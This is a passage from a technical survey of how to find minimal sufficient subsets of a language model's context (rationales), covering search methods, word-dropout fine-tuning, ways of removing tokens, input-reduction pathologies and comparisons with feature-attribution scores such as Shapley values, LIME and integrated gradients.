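Backward selection can also miss the smallest subset. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Eiffel" alone was enough for "Paris", and so were "French" and "capital" together. Suppose "Eiffel" gives a probability of 0.6, and 0.65 with either of the other words, while "French" and "capital" give 0.9 together but 0.2 separately. Backward selection removes "Eiffel" first, because this leaves the highest probability, so it returns "French" and "capital" without ever trying "Eiffel" alone. Greedy search starts with "Eiffel" and stops there. Since each method can find the minimum where the other misses it, it is better to run both and keep the shorter result when there is enough compute.

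### Later methods and the access they require

Greedy search and backward selection need a model's output probabilities but not access to its internal workings. A user who sees only the generated text can use delta debugging, a software engineering technique that reduces a crashing input to the part that causes the crash. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies delta debugging to the worked examples in a prompt for turning students' requests into logical expressions.

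The method splits the text into two segments and tests whether either one alone produces the original output. If so, it continues with that segment. If not, it tries leaving out each segment in turn, and if every removal changes the output, it splits the text more finely. At the end, removing any single remaining piece would change the output. The first part of Carter and colleagues' first proposition gives the same guarantee.

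Delta debugging is very fast when the important text is in one place. If a single piece out of 1,024 is enough, repeated halving finds it in at most 20 tests. If the necessary pieces are scattered, halving removes little text, and the number of tests can grow with the square of the length.

A search with access to probabilities can also swap tokens in and out of the subset, which pruning cannot do. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) introduced parallel local search for text classifiers. It fixes the size of the subset and starts ten separate runs from random subsets of that size. Each run repeatedly tries a slightly different subset and moves to it only if it raises the model's confidence in its original prediction. The whole search uses about 1,000 passes through the model.

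Hase and colleagues compared their method with seven others on six text datasets. It was the only one that consistently beat trying random subsets with the same budget, and it preserved up to 7.6 percentage points more of the model's confidence. They did not test greedy rationalization or backward selection, so it remains unknown which of the three would find the smallest rationales. Finding a smallest subset would also require running their method again for one size after another.

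The basic greedy loop is still in use. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) applies the backward version to a model's written reasoning, repeatedly deleting the token whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the text to be preserved. The aim is to rank the tokens rather than find a smallest subset. The paper leaves more thorough methods to future work, such as beam search, which would keep several partly pruned versions at each step instead of one.

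For long contexts, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser search that looks for the $K$ passages that contribute most to an output. It divides the context into groups of passages, then repeatedly scores the groups, keeps the best $K$ and splits those in half, until each group contains a single passage. For 200 passages and $K = 5$, this means scoring about 60 groups. The method needs the probability of the full output given part of the context.

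Since $K$ is fixed in advance, the result can include passages that the output doesn't need or omit some that it does. Grouping can also give too low a score to passages that support the output only in combination. Wang and colleagues give the example of "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", which together support the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie. To reduce this risk, they test each group alongside various others and average only the largest increases in probability, for example the top 20%.

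The findings of Vakilian and colleagues suggest another shortcut for single-token predictions. If the last 96 tokens are usually enough, a program can first look for a short sufficient run at the end of the context and then search only that run for a rationale. This will sometimes miss a smaller rationale that includes a distant word, but it reduces the number of candidate tokens from thousands to fewer than a hundred.

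Gradients can reduce the computation more, but they require access to the model's weights. A gradient measures how the output responds to a slight change in each input feature, and a single backward pass computes it for all features. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients to choose which pixels to mask, several at a time. For an image with 90,000 pixels, masking 100 at a time takes 900 gradient computations, whereas ordinary backward selection would take about four billion runs. The subset is still certain to be sufficient, but it may be larger than the one the slower method would find.

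A gradient describes the effect of slight changes, so it may poorly predict the effect of removing a token entirely. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by measuring how the gradient itself changes along random directions and using that to estimate the effect of removing each token. It then individually tests the tokens whose estimates are most uncertain.

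The method of Liaw and colleagues estimates all the effects to within an error of about $\varepsilon$, using a number of model evaluations proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.01, this expression is about 215, whether the context has ten thousand tokens or a million, though the true number includes a constant factor and each evaluation takes longer than an ordinary run. The guarantee holds with 99% probability if the model is "stable", which roughly means that joint effects weaken rapidly as they involve more tokens. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Their method would speed up one step of backward selection, but the search would still need a new estimate after every removal or batch of removals.

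Someone who controls the training can avoid the search. Bassan and colleagues train a classifier with an additional output that marks a subset of the input. During training, the classifier makes a second prediction from the marked features alone, and the objective penalises any difference from the original prediction and any unnecessary length. On film reviews, the trained classifier produced a subset in about a millisecond, compared with 14.9 seconds for backward selection. The subsets were longer, at 29% of the review instead of 23%, and 98% of them were sufficient, about the same as for backward selection. Training the classifier this way lowered its accuracy by just under one percentage point. Bassan and colleagues tried the method only on classifiers, which need one subset per input, whereas a language model would need to mark a new subset for every token it predicts.

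## What it means to remove a token

Testing whether a subset of the context is sufficient requires the probability of the next token given that subset alone. A language model doesn't give this directly because it is trained to predict from complete contexts. Marginalisation derives it by averaging the model's predictions over everything that could fill the gaps, weighting each filling by its probability.

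Vafa and colleagues write it out for a text of three tokens whose second token is missing. If $f$ is the network's output for a complete context and $p$ is the probability that follows from it, then

$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_{k} f(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)\, f(y_2 = k \mid y_1),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the first token is "The" and only three tokens can follow it: "dog" with a probability of 0.5, "cat" with 0.3 and "seal" with 0.2. Suppose also that "barked" has a probability of 0.4 after "The dog", zero after "The cat" and 0.3 after "The seal". The probability of "barked" given "The" and a gap is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.26.

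Tokens that come after a gap also matter, because they are evidence about what filled it. To predict a fourth token from "The", a gap and "barked", the average becomes

$$p(y_4 \mid y_1, y_3) = \frac{\sum_k f(k \mid y_1)\, f(y_3 \mid y_1, k)\, f(y_4 \mid y_1, k, y_3)}{\sum_k f(k \mid y_1)\, f(y_3 \mid y_1, k)}.$$

In the example, "barked" rules out "cat" and raises the weight of "dog" from 0.5 to 0.77.

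GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so summing over every way to fill a single gap takes about 50,000 terms. The Supreme Court sentence with six of its ten words missing would take about $10^{28}$. Vafa and colleagues therefore feed the network only the remaining tokens and use its output unchanged. A network returns probabilities for any input, but GPT-2's training doesn't determine what it should return for a text full of gaps.

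### Compatible predictions

Vafa and colleagues call a model compatible if the shortcut works, meaning that $f(y_t \mid y_S)$ is close to $p(y_t \mid y_S)$. They tested this on an artificial language in which the right answer is easy to calculate. Each text has 19 tokens. The first 17 are random zeros and ones, the 18th is an equals sign, and the last is whichever digit appears more often.

Suppose a model has seen only three of the 17 digits, all of them 1s. The majority is 1 if there are at least nine 1s in total, so at least six of the 14 unseen digits must be 1s. The probability of this is

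$$\frac{1}{2^{14}}\sum_{j=6}^{14}\binom{14}{j} = \frac{12{,}911}{16{,}384} \approx 0.79.$$

A compatible model should give "1" a probability of 0.79. A probability of 0.99 would be too high, because three of the 17 tokens are not enough to settle the majority.

Vafa and colleagues trained two small transformers on 50,000 such texts, one in the ordinary way and one with randomly chosen tokens missing. An ordinary test of accuracy would not have distinguished them, because both had a perplexity of 1.8 on complete texts they had not trained on. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On incomplete texts, the model trained with missing tokens gave roughly the right probabilities, while the other model's probabilities did not reflect the uncertainty about the missing digits.

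GPT-2 has the same problem in a more obvious form. If the first word of a text is "the", GPT-2 makes reasonable predictions for the second. But when Vafa and colleagues gave it "the" labelled as a later word in the text, with no words before it, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again.

This matters for rationales because they always include the last token, which is "the" in the Supreme Court sentence. If the model initially predicts another "the", a search has to keep adding words until "constitutionality" becomes more probable than "the". Some of those words might be in the rationale only because they make the fragment look more like normal text.

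### Word dropout

The remedy in Vafa and colleagues' paper is to train the model on texts with randomly removed tokens, which is known as word dropout. The ideal version maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log f(y_t \mid y_{S_{<t}})\right],$$

where $S$ is a random set of positions and $S_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$. The model still has to predict every token, but from an incomplete context. To do this well it has to learn how often each token follows a given fragment, which already averages over whatever was missing. In the majority language, texts that show only three 1s end in "1" 79% of the time, so the model scores best by predicting 0.79.

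Choosing uniformly among all subsets would hardly ever produce a short context, because most subsets of a long text contain about half its tokens. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens. Vafa and colleagues calculate that 99% of subsets sampled this way would keep between 464 and 560 of them, and that the probability of keeping fewer than ten is below $10^{-284}$. Greedy search spends nearly all its time on contexts this short.

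They therefore changed the sampling so that the model trained on the full context half the time. The other half, it trained on a random subset of the tokens, whose size was first drawn at random between one and the full length. Subsets of ten tokens or fewer now came up about once in 200 samples. For their translation model, they instead dropped each token with probability $1 - 1/T$ half the time, where $T$ is the length of the text, leaving one token on average.

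Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large in this way took 15 hours on one GPU, and the model stopped repeating "the". Its perplexity on complete texts also fell, from 18.3 to 17.1. Vafa and colleagues believe this happened because the test texts resembled the fine-tuning texts more than they resembled GPT-2's original training data. OpenAI never released that data, so the researchers used an open imitation of it for both fine-tuning and testing. The translation model, which had no such advantage, scored the same before and after fine-tuning.

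The perplexity figures show that fine-tuning did no obvious harm, but they don't rule out some harm from word dropout. Testing for that would require fine-tuning a second copy of GPT-2 on the same texts with no words missing, because its perplexity might have fallen further.

Word dropout also has a subtler limitation: it trains a model to predict how real texts continue after a fragment, which matches the model's own full-context predictions only as far as those are accurate. The earlier example model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". Training on fragments such as "capital", "Australia" and "is" may teach it to predict "Canberra" from them, because that is what the texts contain. Its predictions from the fragment and the full context would then disagree when the full-context prediction is wrong, which is when someone most wants an explanation.

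### The different-model objection

Zhao and Shan (2024) object in *ReAGent* that fine-tuning makes the method too computationally demanding for large models. They add that the rationales might reflect the fine-tuned model's reasoning instead of the original model's.

The objection that fine-tuning takes too many resources has become stronger with time. Fifteen hours on one GPU was modest, but current models can be hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 Large, and users of a commercial model usually can't fine-tune it for this purpose at all. Zhao and Shan ran greedy rationalization on only the smallest of their three GPT models, which has 354 million parameters, citing the resources that fine-tuning requires.

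Fine-tuning leaves the model's accuracy on complete texts unchanged, but this is a weak reply to the other complaint. The two models of the majority language were equally accurate and still behaved differently on fragments. In later work, Carter and colleagues found something similar with image classifiers. They reduced images to the 5% of pixels that mattered most to one network, which still classified 94.8% of them correctly. A second network with the same design and training data but a different random starting point classified only 25.8% correctly. A fine-tuned model should be much closer to the original than an independently trained network would be, because it starts from the original's weights, but equal accuracy doesn't show that it is.

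Another reply is that greedy search also runs on the unmodified model. Vafa and colleagues tried this on short prompts, such as one that mentions Japan and later leads up to the name of its capital. Rationales averaged 13.1 tokens for the original GPT-2 and 7.1 for the fine-tuned one, and for both models they always included the relevant earlier word, such as "Japan".

If the six additional tokens only keep gaps in the text from disrupting the original GPT-2's predictions, the shorter rationale is the better explanation. But the original model may rely on more of the context, in which case the shorter rationale describes a different model. The averages don't distinguish these possibilities. A more direct test would be to fill the gaps in each short rationale with many plausible words and run the original GPT-2 on the resulting texts. If it usually still predicts "Tokyo", the rationale holds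 for the original model too, regardless of whether the fine-tuned model is trustworthy.

The objection no longer applies if the fine-tuned model is the one people use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) goes further by including masks in the original training. Its model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore masked tokens in texts where anything from none to all of the tokens were masked. A mask is therefore a normal input, which indicates that the model has no information about that position. Madsen and colleagues use the term "validity" for the requirement that an explanation rely only on kinds of input changes that occurred in training. They report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This approach works for anyone choosing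 a new model, but it doesn't help someone who needs to explain a prediction that an existing model has already made.

An existing model's outputs can be corrected without changing the network. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study what they call missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions caused by missing inputs. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, it predicts "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

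Their method, MCal, freezes the model and applies a linear function to its output scores $z$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for an incomplete input matches, as often as possible, what the model predicted for the complete one. If the model wrongly predicted "Sydney" for the complete input, the target is still "Sydney", not the correct answer. I think this is the right target for an explanation, and one could fine-tune a copy of a language model on partial contexts with the same target.

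MCal is hard to apply to next-token prediction because it has $m^2 + m$ parameters for $m$ possible outputs. That number is small for a multiple-choice question, but for GPT-2's vocabulary it is about 2.5 billion, more than three times the number of parameters in GPT-2 Large. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting with large vocabularies and suggest simpler forms of $W$. A linear correction also can't recover information that the network failed to extract from the fragment.

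### Four ways to remove a word

So far, removing a token has meant leaving it out. Three alternatives are common, and the choice of method can change which subsets count as sufficient.

**Deletion** takes a token out and puts nothing in its place. The remaining words can keep their original position numbers, as in Vafa and colleagues' experiment with "the", or be renumbered as a shorter text. Renumbering is the only option for someone who can only send the model ordinary text, and it can create a new meaning, as when the sentence about the soup loses its "not". Nothing in the renumbered input shows that a word is missing.

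**A neutral filler** replaces each removed token with the same uninformative value, so the text keeps its length. Carter and colleagues considered three fillers for their sufficient input subsets: zeros, the average value of a feature, and values drawn at random from the data. The average and the random values changed predictions by about the same amount. Zeros changed them more, which suggested that zero carried information for the networks. They chose the average because it takes little computation and always gives the same result. For text, this is the average of the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, and it corresponds to no actual word. BERT, a model trained by filling in blanks, has a mask token for this purpose, but GPT-2 does not.

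**Plausible replacements** from another model make the altered text look natural. Zhao and Shan use RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to replace a random 30% of the tokens at a time, and measure how much this lowers the probability of the prediction. This approximates the average over possible fillings, though RoBERTa, rather than the model under study, determines which fillings are plausible. RoBERTa may also restore the removed token, as it probably would with "Court" after "Supreme".

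**The strict version** requires the prediction to stay the same for every possible filling. In symbols, $S$ is sufficient for the input $x$ if $g(x') = g(x)$ for all inputs $x'$ that agree with $x$ on $S$, where $g$ is the model's decision. The literature calls such a subset a sufficient reason, an abductive explanation or, in logic, a prime implicant, usually with the added condition that it is minimal. Anchors, a method from 2018 by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, relaxes the requirement. The prediction only has to stay the same with high probability when the other features come from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

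$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g(z) = g(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

The majority language shows how far these can differ. Suppose a model counts perfectly and predicts whichever digit is more common among those it receives. Given nine 1s and eight 0s, it predicts "1". How many of the 1s are enough for this prediction?

| What fills the gaps | Fewest 1s needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
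| The average value, one half | 1 |
| Zeros | 9 |
| Random digits, where "1" must be the likelier result | 1 |
| Random digits, where "1" must result at least 95% of the time | 6 |
| Every possible combination of digits | 9 |

All of these answers are correct. A single 1 is enough to make the result more likely than not, and nine are needed to guarantee it. Filling with zeros also gives nine, but for a bad reason, because each zero is meant to be neutral but counts as a vote for the other side.

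The disagreement is just as large for real classifiers. Bassan, Eliav and Gur ran Anchors on a BERT classifier of film reviews, and it selected about 1% of each review on average. The classification stayed the same for 89% of the reviews when random words replaced the other 99% of the text, but for only 40% when mask tokens replaced it. They also trained two self-explaining classifiers, one with mask tokens in the gaps and one with random words. For one negative review, scattered words such as "Don't" and "off" were enough with mask tokens, while the subset found with random words contained longer phrases such as "really hard" and "wandering off the tv", presumably because a stray positive word could otherwise have changed the result.

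Anyone reporting a rationale therefore needs to state how they removed the other tokens. For next-token prediction, averaging over plausible fillings is the best method, because that is what "the probability given this subset" means. The strict version is about whether the prediction is guaranteed, which matters mainly where a single exception could be dangerous.

### How far the strict version has come

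Strict sufficiency is practical to check for some simpler models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the general approach. A program translates the classifier into logical or arithmetic constraints, and a solver searches for a filling that would change the prediction. If the solver proves that none exists, the subset is sufficient. The survey reports efficient versions for random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) also works with boosted trees, where the constraint is easy to write down because the prediction depends only on whether the trees' outputs sum to at least zero.

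Neural networks are much harder, because even checking one subset means ruling out every possible exception. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest strictly sufficient subset is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class of problems that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. In their experiments, they relaxed the problem by letting the pixels outside the subset change only slightly and by looking for exceptions with an automated attack, which can miss some. The self-explaining networks they trained marked 1.4% of the pixels as sufficient in images of handwritten digits, and the attack failed to change the prediction for 99% of the images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the networks marked 0.5% of the pixels, and the attack failed for 81% of the images. For text, they tested only mask tokens and random words as replacements.

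*Procedure without Judgment* (November 2026) avoids the difficulty of checking a neural network because the language model has to explain a simple rule over a handful of named features. The experiment measures whether a model can carry out the search within 30 turns. It does not show how to find strictly sufficient subsets for the language model's own predictions, and I know of no method that can do this for a model of useful size.

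### Subsets that look like nonsense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a reading comprehension model a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments", with a confidence of 0.78. The researchers then repeatedly removed the least important word from the question, as long as the answer stayed the same. Only the word "did" remained, and the model's confidence had risen to 0.91.

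This procedure, called input reduction, shortened the questions or sentences to between 1.5 and 2.3 words on average across three tasks (reading comprehension, answering questions about images, and judging whether one sentence follows from another). People's scores on the reading task fell from 81 with the original questions to 32 with the reduced ones. When asked to compare reduced questions with random words from the same question, people had almost no preference.

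By the definition, "did" is sufficient, at least as far as the question is concerned, since the paragraph stayed intact. Is it an explanation?

One reading is that the problem lies in the model, which seems to ignore most of the question. A faithful explanation should reveal this, even if the explanation looks silly. Carter and colleagues make this argument about image classifiers. If a network relies on meaningless patterns, a method that always returns sensible-looking explanations hides the problem.

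The other reading is that the test is at fault. The model saw no one-word questions in training, so its response to "did" is arbitrary and is weak evidence of how it handled the original. The search makes this worse because it tries many fragments and keeps whichever ones preserve the answer. If the model responds erratically to even a small share of fragments, the search is likely to find them. Feng and colleagues themselves attribute the behavior to overconfidence, meaning that the model hasn't learned to lower its confidence when a question makes no sense.

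I think both readings are right about different cases, and there are several ways to tell them apart.

The simplest alternative to removing a word is to replace it with one that keeps the sentence natural. Feng and colleagues' best example is the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", asked about a paragraph that says where both the Broncos and the Panthers practised. Input reduction removes "Broncos" first, and the model stays just as confident, although no one could now tell which team the question is about. This is more worrying than the reduction to "did", because only one word is missing. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would test whether the model uses the name. If the answer doesn't change, the model is ignoring the team, and a missing word can't be the reason. If the answer does change, the model was reading the name and fell back on a default when it was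 missing.

A second approach is to train a new model on only the fragments. Carter and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. They kept the 5% of pixels that their backward selection ranked highest in each image and blacked out the rest. People could identify only 19% of these images. But networks trained on such fragments classified new fragments with 92.5% accuracy, the same as networks of that design achieved on full images. With a random 5% of the pixels, accuracy was about 50%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that networks exploit and people can't see. They call this overinterpretation.

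The experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because the program that chose the pixels had access to the full image and the original network's prediction, and which pixels it chose can reveal that prediction. If it tended to keep pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could learn to distinguish them by position alone, even if the colours were meaningless. Carter and colleagues partly guarded against this by selecting pixels for the predicted category instead of the correct one, so that the fragments don't reveal the right answer when the original network was wrong. But the original network was rarely wrong, so revealing its prediction usually still reveals the right answer. Training a network on the positions, with every selected pixel in the same colour, would show how much of the 92.5% comes from position alone.

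A third kind of evidence is whether a fragment has the same effect on other models. If it contains a pattern that is common in the data, other models should have learned it too. The two studies got opposite results. Feng and colleagues tested 150 reduced sentences from the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has three possible answers. A model with a different design gave the same answer as the first for 81% of them. That suggests a property of the data, and other researchers had already shown that models can do fairly well on this dataset without reading the first sentence. Carter and colleagues' image fragments mostly failed to transfer, with an accuracy of 26% to 29% on three other networks. They take this to mean that the images contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own selection. But we would also expect this result if many of the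 fragments were quirks of a single network.

Finally, one can retrain the model to handle fragments and check whether the reduced inputs are still nonsense. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be as uncertain as possible about the reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal questions stayed the same, but "did" alone was no longer enough to preserve the model's answer. The question now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", and the average length of reduced questions on the reading task rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. This supports the view that the problem was mostly in how the model handled fragments. If the model had relied on words like "did" to answer normal questions, training it not to should have lowered its accuracy.

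Feng and colleagues also tried the same fine-tuning with randomly shortened inputs, and it didn't help. This is a concern for word dropout, which also removes words at random, although word dropout teaches the model to make good predictions from fragments and not just to be unsure about them. A search for the smallest sufficient subset looks for unusual fragments, and training on random ones may include few of those, so a model can be compatible on average and still behave strangely on the fragments that the search selects.

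### How current models handle missing words

The models in these experiments are small and old. Current models are trained on far more text, including notes, search queries and other writing with missing words. They might therefore handle inputs with removed tokens better, though the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested the popular advice to save money by writing prompts like a caveman. They removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few other kinds of words from the questions in five standard benchmarks, and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell sharply. They also gave the models the full questions but told them to answer in the same clipped style. GPT-5.4 was 1.6 times as accurate in that case, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 2.7 times as accurate, so Claude's accuracy on the clipped questions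 can't have been above about 37%. The clipped questions didn't save money on most of the commercial models, because the models wrote longer answers to them. GPT-5.4, for example, received 15 fewer tokens on average but wrote 18 more.

This doesn't prove that the models mishandle gaps, because some of the shortened questions will be impossible to answer. Without prepositions, "from 5 to 8" and "5 of 8" look much the same. A comparison with people who read the same shortened questions, like the one Feng and colleagues made, would distinguish the effect of lost information from the models' confusion.

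Models tolerate far more deletion when a search chooses what to delete. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* removed an average of 65% of the characters from prompts with worked examples without changing the logical content of the output. Larger models generally needed less of the prompt. The search removed 86% of it for Llama-3.3-70B and 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models may be better at interpreting fragments, or they may already be able to do the task and hardly need the examples.

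Neutral fillers also cause problems. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) notes that large numbers of blank spaces or masked tokens lower a language model's accuracy, even though they contain no distracting content. If a filler itself lowers accuracy, the words it replaces will seem more important than they were.

Fine-tuning doesn't always solve the problem either. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing each word by a placeholder with probability one half, then measured how far missing words shifted the overall distribution of its answers. On their scale, where zero means no shift, the result was 0.17 for one set of questions and 0.15 for another. The same treatment brought image classifiers below 0.03. Part of the reason may be that they kept the removal probability fixed during fine-tuning but tested the model with anything from none to 90% of the words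 missing. Vafa and colleagues avoided this mistake by varying the size of the subsets, and their version might work better on Llama too.

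## Rationales compared with importance scores for every token

Most methods for explaining a single prediction score the importance of every token in the context, rather than selecting some of the tokens. Researchers call this feature attribution. For a context of $n$ tokens, such a method returns scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, which software then displays by colouring important words dark and the rest pale. The methods define importance in different ways, so two of them can give quite different scores to the same text.

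### How the main methods compute a score

Let $N$ be the full context, and let $F(S)$ be the probability or log-probability, depending on the method, that the model assigns to the predicted token when it receives only the tokens in $S$.

The most direct method leaves out one token at a time and measures the loss:

$$a_i = F(N) - F(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

This is the test of whether a token is necessary, but it gives a number instead of a yes or no. Trinh and colleagues apply the same formula to whole passages. The formula requires one run of the model per token or passage, plus one for the full context. Liaw and colleagues list ways to reduce this computation, such as reusing the parts that the runs share or measuring the effects on a proxy model. Shilpika and colleagues compute the exact average over everything that could fill the token's place, rather than deleting the token. This is manageable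 with a single gap, though they tried it on only seven prompts.

Gradients take much less computation. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding $e_i$, and a common score multiplies the embedding by the gradient of the output:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}.$$

However, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that the gradient can be zero even when a larger change to the token would alter the output.

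Integrated gradients partly solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $e'$, often all zeros, to the real input $e$:

$$a_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(e' + \alpha(e - e'))}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the original input and its output on the baseline. They depend on the choice of baseline, just as a rationale's sufficiency depends on what replaces the tokens outside it.

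Attention scores use weights that a transformer computes anyway. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives the tokens it reads weights that add up to one, then takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. The simplest score averages a token's weight over all $H$ heads in all $L$ layers:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_i^{(\ell,h)}.$$

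An attention weight shows which tokens a head draws information from, but not what effect that information has. Shilpika and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 finding that very different attention weights can lead to similar predictions.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Start with an empty context, add the tokens one at a time in some order, and record how much the output rises when token $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all $n!$ orders $\pi$:

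$$a_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[F(\pi_{<i} \cup \{i\}) - F(\pi_{<i})\right],$$

where $\pi_{<i}$ contains the tokens that come before $i$ in that order. The exact calculation requires the output for all $2^n$ subsets, so in practice people estimate it from a sample.

LIME approximates the model with a simpler one that is accurate only near the text in question. The procedure has two steps:

1. Make many copies of the text with random words deleted, and record the model's output for each.
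2. Fit a linear model $b + \sum_i a_i v_i$ to these outputs, where $v_i$ is 1 if the copy contains word $i$ and 0 if not. Copies that are closer to the original count for more.

The coefficients $a_i$ are the scores. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes SHAP, a popular method from 2017, as combining the two ideas in a linear approximation whose coefficients are Shapley values.

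### A comparison with two tokens

The differences are easiest to see when only two tokens matter. In the Marco example, either mention of Rome was enough for the prediction, while in the mustard example the prediction required both "hot" and "dog". Suppose the other words stay in place, and let $F$ be 1 if the model makes the prediction and 0 if it doesn't.

Leaving out only one of the two mentions of Rome doesn't change the prediction, so both mentions score 0. Leaving out either "hot" or "dog" changes the prediction, so both words score 1.

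Shapley values average each word's contribution to $F$ over the two orders in which the words can be added. Whichever mention of Rome is added first raises $F$ from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each averages one half. With "hot" and "dog", the first word added contributes nothing and the second raises $F$ from 0 to 1, so each again averages one half.

Gradients require values between absent and present. A simple choice is to let $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0 to 1, with $F = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ for Rome and $F = x_1x_2$ for mustard. When both tokens are fully present, each gradient is 0 for Rome and 1 for mustard, which equals the drop in $F$ from leaving one token out. Along the path $x_1 = x_2 = \alpha$, each gradient is $1 - \alpha$ for Rome and $\alpha$ for mustard, and both average to one half as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

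| Method | Either token is enough (Rome) | It takes both tokens (mustard) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving one out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| LIME, with all four copies weighted equally | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Rationale | one token | both tokens |

Leaving out one token distinguishes the two cases, but it gives "Rome" the same score as a word with no effect. Shapley values show that both tokens matter, but not whether either one is enough or both are needed. The length of the rationale shows how much evidence the prediction requires. But the rationale for Rome omits the other mention, while the collections of separate subsets that Carter and colleagues produce would include it.

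Repeated evidence is common, because several retrieved documents often state the same fact. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with leave-one-out scoring in teams of AI agents. If two agents do identical work, removing either makes no difference, so neither gets any credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains duplicated evidence, removal-based scores can concentrate on the question itself, because no sensible answer is possible without it. Attention, by contrast, gives the duplicates too much credit.

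Some methods score combinations of tokens as well. In the formulas above, the term $x_1x_2$ has a coefficient of −1 when the tokens are alternatives and +1 when both are needed, so a score for the pair separates cases that Shapley values do not distinguish. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) discusses SPEX, which assumes that only a few combinations matter and searches for those. On questions that require facts from several documents, SPEX was 20% more faithful than methods that score each input separately. A later version, ProxySPEX, is about as faithful with a tenth of the model runs. Complicated combinations are still hard for people to interpret.

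### Turning scores into a rationale

Scores can be turned into a subset either by taking a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens or by adding tokens in order of their scores until the model makes the original prediction again. Only the second method guarantees a sufficient subset. It is also much faster than greedy search, since a rationale of ten tokens takes about ten runs of the model once the scores are available.

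The resulting subset can be no better than the order in which tokens are added. In the example about Marco, leave-one-out gives both mentions of Rome a score of zero, so every word with even a slight positive effect would enter the subset before them. Shapley values rank both mentions highly, so with a limit of two tokens, the second would duplicate the first.

Carter and colleagues tested both conversions on beer reviews for which their network predicted an aroma rating of at least 0.85. They ordered the words by integrated gradients, by LIME, and by the effect of masking each word on its own. When they took only as many words as their own subsets contained, the predicted rating often fell well below 0.85. They then added words in order until the rating reached the threshold:

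| Order of the words | Median length (share of the review) | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

Requiring sufficiency roughly doubled the typical subset length for LIME and integrated gradients, and in the worst cases the subset included most of the review. Masking one word at a time produced much shorter subsets, only about a third longer than those from backward selection.

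The comparison favours backward selection, which searches directly for what the test measures. Backward selection also used the same filler as the test, an average embedding, whereas LIME deleted words. Integrated gradients was at a further disadvantage because Carter and colleagues scored each word by adding up the absolute values for the 100 numbers in its embedding. A word that strongly lowered the rating therefore ranked as high as one that strongly raised it, and adding a word that lowers the rating makes the subset longer without bringing the prediction back. Integrated gradients might have done better with signed scores.

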